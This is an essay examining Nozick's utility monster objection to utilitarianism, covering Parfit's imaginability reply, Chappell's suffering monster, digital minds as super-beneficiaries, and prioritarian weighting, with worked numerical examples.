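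The exception for the wealthiest is an obvious weakness. *On Cesco's Behalf* (2016), a student's post on a course blog, objects that some poor people might be desperate enough to sell themselves to a rich murderer. The post also describes how a professor had taught the underlying point the previous semester, using the example of stealing a student's laptop. If he got more pleasure from stealing it than the student suffered from losing it, a utilitarian calculation would justify the theft. The example is useful for teaching because it doesn't need an imaginary creature.

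Posner's sadist changes the argument, because a utilitarian can answer this example by refusing to count pleasure that people take in others' suffering. That may be an awkward amendment to a theory that treats utility as the only thing of value. It also does not answer Nozick's example, because his monster may take no interest in its victims' pain and benefit from them as we benefit from food.

### From sacrifice to shares

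The most common retelling leaves out the victims and has the monster get more utility than anyone else from each unit of a resource. An apple might give an ordinary person 1 unit of pleasure and the monster 100, so the utilitarian gives the monster the apple, and then the next one. People usually tell this version to show that utilitarianism is less egalitarian than it looks.

The resource version is much closer to Sen's pleasure-wizard than to the passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick objected that utilitarians would use people as means, but in this version the monster gains only from apples. If nobody owns the apples yet, giving them all to the monster violates no one's property rights, so a defender of side constraints has no immediate reason to object. The objection is now about fair shares, which is strange to attribute to Nozick because he rejected the idea that justice requires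 any particular pattern of distribution.

The resource version also depends on how quickly the monster's marginal utility falls. If every apple gives it 100 units of utility, however many it has eaten, it should get all of them. Suppose instead that its utility is 100 times the square root of its income, while an ordinary person's is just the square root. To maximize total utility, a utilitarian would give the monster 10,000 times as much income as the person, who would get about 0.01 out of 100 units. He would starve on that, but with a less extreme monster he might live tolerably. Nozick avoided this complication by stipulating that the monster gains more than others lose from "any" sacrifice they make.

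The two versions can overlap. If food is scarce and the monster gets all of it, everyone else dies, which is a sacrifice in Nozick's sense. But when resources are plentiful, a monster that converts apples into pleasure very efficiently might leave people unharmed once it had eaten its fill, while a monster that benefits from human deaths would still threaten them.

Some retellings also make the monster greedy, or have it claim that it deserves a larger share because it is sadder than everyone else and needs more happiness to catch up. Nozick's monster makes no claims. The argument from sadness isn't utilitarian either, since it appeals to how badly off the monster is, while a utilitarian considers only how much it would gain. If an unhappy monster gained little from each apple, an egalitarian would still have a strong reason to give it apples, but a utilitarian would have only a weak one.

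### "Gains" and "sums"

A misquotation that circulates widely online has helped blur the example further. It has "enormously greater sums of utility" where Nozick wrote "gains in utility", and it replaces his verdict, "unacceptably", with an ellipsis. An academic journal printed the same "sums of utility" wording in 2024.

A sum of utility more naturally means the total that a being has, while a gain is the difference that a particular act makes to that total. A charitable reader can still take "sums of utility from any sacrifice" to mean the monster's gains, in which case little has changed. *Humans are utility monsters*, a forum essay, defines the monster by its capacity, as a creature "somehow more capable of experiencing pleasure" than everyone else combined. Such a creature might already be as happy as it can be, or have no use for human victims.

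Suppose a blissful being has 1,000 units of utility and would still have 1,000 after eating three people who have 10 each. Despite its enormous utility, it would gain nothing by eating them, so a total utilitarian would protect the three people. Now suppose a being in agony has −1,000 units and would rise to −100 by eating them. It would still be far worse off than its victims had been, but it would gain 900 units while they lost 30, so the miserable being is the utility monster by Nozick's definition.

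## Does the utility monster refute utilitarianism?

Nozick gave his objection in so few words that it helps to write it out as an argument:

1. If total utilitarianism is true, we ought to sacrifice everyone to a utility monster if we ever meet one.
2. It would be wrong to sacrifice everyone to a utility monster.
3. Therefore, total utilitarianism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so utilitarians have to reject one of them. They can't easily deny that their theory requires the sacrifice, because Nozick defined the monster so that it would. They could say that no such being is possible, perhaps because there is a limit to how good any life can be, but this works only if the limit is low enough to rule out the monster. Some utilitarians instead deny that the sacrifice would be wrong, and accept it. Others argue that we shouldn't trust our sense that it is wrong, because the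 creature we picture when we read Nozick's sentence is not the one he described.

### Can anyone imagine the monster?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) supposes that several billion people live on starvation rations while the monster gets everything else. A small fraction of what it has would relieve their misery. If this distribution produces the most happiness, the monster's life must be millions of times better than any human life we know of. Parfit asks us to think of the luckiest person we know and imagine a life a million times as much worth living. He compares the gap with the one between our best lives and those of barely conscious creatures, such as Plato's "contented oysters", and concludes that we can't imagine the monster's life "even in the dimmest way".

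Parfit calls the monster a "deep impossibility", meaning that it could exist only if the laws of nature, including those of human nature, were very different. In *Reasons and Persons* he allows that such a case may still be a "partial test" of a moral principle. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004) he goes further and says that we cannot test a principle by applying it to a case we cannot imagine. The first position is easier to defend. Nobody can picture a billion deaths, but we can easily judge that they would be worse than a million. And someone who thinks that no gain to one being could justify killing everyone else doesn't need to picture any particular gain.

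Parfit prefers to test total utilitarianism with the vast population of his Repugnant Conclusion rather than with Nozick's monster. He compares ten billion people with excellent lives to a much larger population whose members never suffer but have only "muzak and potatoes". If an excellent life contains 100 units of happiness and a drab one contains 1, the ten billion excellent lives total a trillion units, and more than a trillion drab lives would exceed that. Parfit considers this the better test because we know what a drab life would be like and only have to imagine very many of them. We could never face this choice in practice, but only because the world's resources are limited.

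Parfit's case is a serious problem for anyone who ranks populations by total happiness, but it lacks the feature Nozick objected to. If the two populations consist of different people, nobody in the drab one has lost an excellent life, and nobody has died for its sake. It also isn't clear that Parfit's case is much easier to imagine than Nozick's, since we can't picture a trillion people either. A reader who can judge that no number of drab lives would be enough can also judge that no amount of bliss for the monster would be enough.

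A simpler way around Parfit's reply is to use fewer victims. His monster needs a life millions of times better than ours because it has billions of victims. In the earlier example, the monster had three victims and everyone started with 10 units. Killing the three increases total utility if the monster ends up above 40, so its life must be more than four times as good as each of theirs was. With one victim, it only has to be more than twice as good. If we can make such comparisons at all, we can imagine differences of that size, and killing three people to make a contented being ecstatic still looks wrong.

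The argument needs only one case in which utilitarianism gives the wrong answer, even if philosophers already knew of similar ones. A utilitarian could reply that the small case is just another example of killing a few people for a greater total, and that the monster adds nothing to it, which may well be true but doesn't answer the argument.

### Large gains without an extraordinary life

Parfit also assumes that a monster must end up far better off than everyone else. But a miserable being can satisfy Nozick's definition, and when a utilitarian divides resources, only marginal utility matters. Let x be nearly all the resources and s a very small amount. With diminishing marginal utility, the utilitarian will give the monster m nearly everything if

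uₘ′(x) ≥ uⱼ′(s)

for every other person j. Subtracting 1,000 units from the monster's utility at every level of resources could make its life wretched, but it would change neither side of this inequality, so the utilitarian would divide the resources exactly as before.

This corrects Parfit's description of the monster but does not fully answer him. However well or badly off the monster is at the start, its gain must be enormous to outweigh the losses of billions of people, and a gain that large is no easier to imagine than the quality of life Parfit describes. The gain becomes easier to imagine if many beings share it, or if it consists of relief from suffering.

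People with unusually long lives could share such a gain. Suppose that everyone gets the same happiness from the same yearly income, with diminishing marginal utility, and that a life's utility is the sum of the utility of its years. If two people have the same lifetime income, the one who lives longer has less to spend each year, so an extra unit of income does that person more good. A utilitarian will therefore equalize income per year, and someone who lives ten times as long will get ten times as much in total.

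One such person couldn't take much from a large population. Methuselah, who lived 969 years according to the Bible, would get about twelve times an ordinary person's share, and in a town of a thousand his neighbors would hardly notice. But if half the population lived a hundred times as long as the other half, the long-lived half would get 99 percent of the resources, and each short-lived person would get about 2 percent of an equal share.

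The long-lived people's days are no better than anyone else's, so Parfit can't object that their lives are unimaginably good. It is less clear that the utilitarian division is wrong, because everyone gets the same income per year of life, which some people would call fair. The effect is also modest when lifespans differ by more realistic amounts. If half the population lived 40 percent longer than the rest, the short-lived would still get 83 percent of an equal share.

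Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) argues that future computer minds could be utility monsters, which it calls "super-beneficiaries", because they might multiply quickly, experience thousands of years in one calendar year, or feel pleasures beyond any human's. It adds that most reasonable views besides utilitarianism would also give these minds strong claims to scarce resources. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate one mind outweighing us with many minds doing so together.

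### A monster in agony

In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) tries to make the monster's gain imaginable by starting from suffering. He first considers spreading happiness over time, so that each sacrifice gives the monster another century of bliss, but he doubts that good years simply add up. It seems irrational to give up fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred good years or instant death. This suggests that a hundred good years are worth less than twice as much as fifty, perhaps because a normal lifespan is long enough to complete the projects that matter most to us. A reasonable dislike of risk could also explain the choice. But if Chappell is right, happiness in a single life may have an upper limit, and the calculation about long lives was too simple.

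He sees no such limit on suffering. He imagines a being that lives for an immense time, suffers terribly at every moment, and cannot die. A reader of his earlier blog version, *Negative Utility Monsters* (2018), had pointed out that if the monster could die, we could kill it, which would end its suffering and leave everyone else with the cake.

Suppose we find a large pile of unowned resources. Each unit could spare either a human a week of mild suffering or the monster a year of torture. Under utilitarianism, we should give everything to the monster, and Chappell thinks this is very plausibly correct. If so, one individual's interests can outweigh everyone else's combined, and that alone can't be what is wrong in Nozick's case.

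Chappell then imagines a harder case for utilitarians, in which humanity has only a few years left and there will be no future generations whatever we do. We can enjoy those years, or we can give up what we have and die sooner to relieve the monster's remaining suffering. He grants that it is much less obvious here that we must all sacrifice ourselves, but calls that verdict "perfectly defensible". Utilitarians may suspect their critics of favoring us merely because we happen to have the resources already.

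One of Chappell's explanations for our different reaction to Nozick's monster develops Parfit's reply. When we try to imagine a being with an unlimited capacity for happiness, we instead picture one with a fairly modest limit, which would become only a little happier by eating us. We rightly judge that feeding everyone to that creature would be terrible, and a utilitarian would agree, because it would greatly reduce total utility. But we mistake this for a judgment about the creature Nozick described.

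Chappell has a different explanation for readers who insist that they can imagine Nozick's monster. He takes Nozick's monster to be reasonably well off already, whereas his own is the worst-off being in existence, and many people think benefits matter more when they go to someone worse off. He expects utilitarians to find this familiar disagreement less threatening. They can treat the intuition as a rule of thumb learned from ordinary life, where resources usually do more good for people who have less.

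Both explanations may be partly right, but Chappell's comparison changes more than the monster's starting point. In the case where helping seems clearly right, nobody owns the resources and nobody dies. He sets rights aside to isolate the idea that one individual should not outweigh everyone else, but Nozick introduced the monster while discussing limits on what we may do to people. For a closer comparison, suppose that killing three healthy people, who have 10 units each, would raise a being from −1,000 to −910. It gains 90 units and they lose 30, as in the original example. Someone who still refuses to kill them can't be objecting that the being is already well off, but a side constraint would explain the refusal.

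An anonymous referee suggested a case to Chappell that separates concern for the worst off from reluctance to favor one individual. The monster's welfare is at −220, and nine other people are each at −200. Each of ten units of a resource would relieve two points of the monster's suffering or one point of someone else's. If we give all ten to the monster, everyone ends up at −200, so the total is higher and welfare is perfectly equal. If we give one to each individual, the monster ends up at −218 and the others at −199. Some people prefer the even split. Chappell thinks it would be unfair to ignore the monster's greater need, and he suspects that those who disagree will not be very sure of their view.

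### Accepting the sacrifice

A utilitarian can also accept sacrificing everyone to Nozick's original monster. In Parfit's sketch of this defense, the monster would resemble a god, and in its presence we might begin to doubt our right to equality with it, just as we don't think the lower animals have a right to equality with us. Parfit grants that this reply has some force. But its appeal comes from the monster's rank, which a utilitarian ignores.

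The utilitarian would do better to emphasize that if we spare ourselves, we deprive the monster of far more than we keep, and it has done nothing to deserve that. Chappell's suspicion of bias is also relevant, since everyone who judges the case is a prospective victim.

This position is consistent, and the example alone can't refute someone who holds it. But he must also accept smaller cases, such as killing three contented people because a fourth would gain slightly more from their deaths than they would lose. He would have to be more confident that utilitarianism is true than that these killings would be wrong, and most people are not.

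### Giving priority to the worse off

If people reject the sacrifice because Nozick's monster is already well off, prioritarianism should handle the case better than utilitarianism. *Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, a prioritarian applies a function that always rises but gets less and less steep to each person's lifetime well-being, then adds up the results. If the function is the square root, for example, raising someone from 0 to 10 adds about 3.2 to the sum, while raising someone from 90 to 100 adds only about 0.5.

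In the example with three people and a monster at 10 units each, leaving everyone alone gives 4√10, or about 12.6. Sacrificing the people to raise the monster to 100 gives only 10, so this prioritarian refuses where a total utilitarian would agree. But the sacrifice wins once the monster's level M is high enough that

√M > 4√10, or M > 160.

With n victims, M must exceed 10(n + 1)². For eight billion people, that is about 640 quintillion units, compared with about 80 billion for a total utilitarian. Parfit's doubts about what we can imagine therefore apply even more strongly here. But if monsters of every size are possible, some exceed even this threshold.

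A prioritarian can prevent this by capping how much a life can count. For example, if a life at level u counts for u/(u + 10), each individual at 10 counts for 0.5, and no life, however good, counts for as much as 1.

| Outcome | Total utility | Sum of square roots | Sum with an upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 40 | 12.6 | 2.00 |
| Sacrifice, monster at 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 0.91 |
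| Sacrifice, monster at 160 | 160 | 12.6 | 0.94 |
| Sacrifice, monster at 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 0.99 |

Under these weights, sacrificing everyone to a monster is never the better outcome, because leaving everyone alone gives a total of 2 and the monster by itself always counts for less than 1. This holds even with a single victim, since one person and a monster with 10 units each already add up to 1.

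The drawback is that large gains to the well off count for almost nothing. Someone at 1,000 already counts for about 0.99, so no further improvement in his life can add as much as 0.01. Raising another person from 0 to 0.1 would count for more than giving him a million years of bliss. Different weights would change the level at which this happens, but any upper limit has the same effect on people who are well enough off.

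An upper limit doesn't help against Chappell's suffering monster either. Prioritarian weights grow as well-being falls, so there is no limit to how heavily a bad enough life can count. Chappell cites Theron Pummer's paper "The Priority Monster" on a problem that may follow. If one being is much worse off than the rest of us, a prioritarian might have to impose great harms on everyone else to give it the slightest relief. A utilitarian would refuse, because the harms would outweigh the relief.

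### From rejecting the sacrifice to side constraints

A prioritarian whose weights have an upper limit refuses to feed anyone to Nozick's monster, but he needn't accept side constraints. If he maximizes the weighted sum, he rejects most of the protections that side constraints are meant to give. He will kill one person at welfare level 10 to save five others at the same level, because he loses 0.5 in weighted value and saves 2.5. He will also punish an innocent man if that prevents enough harm to the victims of a riot, and tax a rich man to help a poor one if nothing worse follows.

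Other people might reject the sacrifice because they believe in rights that give way when enough is at stake, or in Nozick's own hierarchy of moral status. Since all these views can condemn feeding people to the monster, our reaction doesn't show which is correct.

Nozick acknowledged the general difficulty twelve pages before he introduced the monster, in a footnote on page 29 warning that arguments against maximizing do not establish side constraints. He wanted philosophers to precisely formulate and investigate a range of moral structures, and he thought a new one might prove the most suitable. He had also written, in an earlier essay on moral structure, that people's actual moral views may differ in structure.

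An argument for side constraints against a prioritarian needs a case where the beneficiaries are no better off than the person sacrificed. Thomson's example of Charles meets this condition if Charles and the five hostages have equally good lives ahead of them. A prioritarian who maximizes would kill Charles to save the five. Anyone who thinks this is wrong has a reason to accept a constraint, and the monster example doesn't provide that reason.
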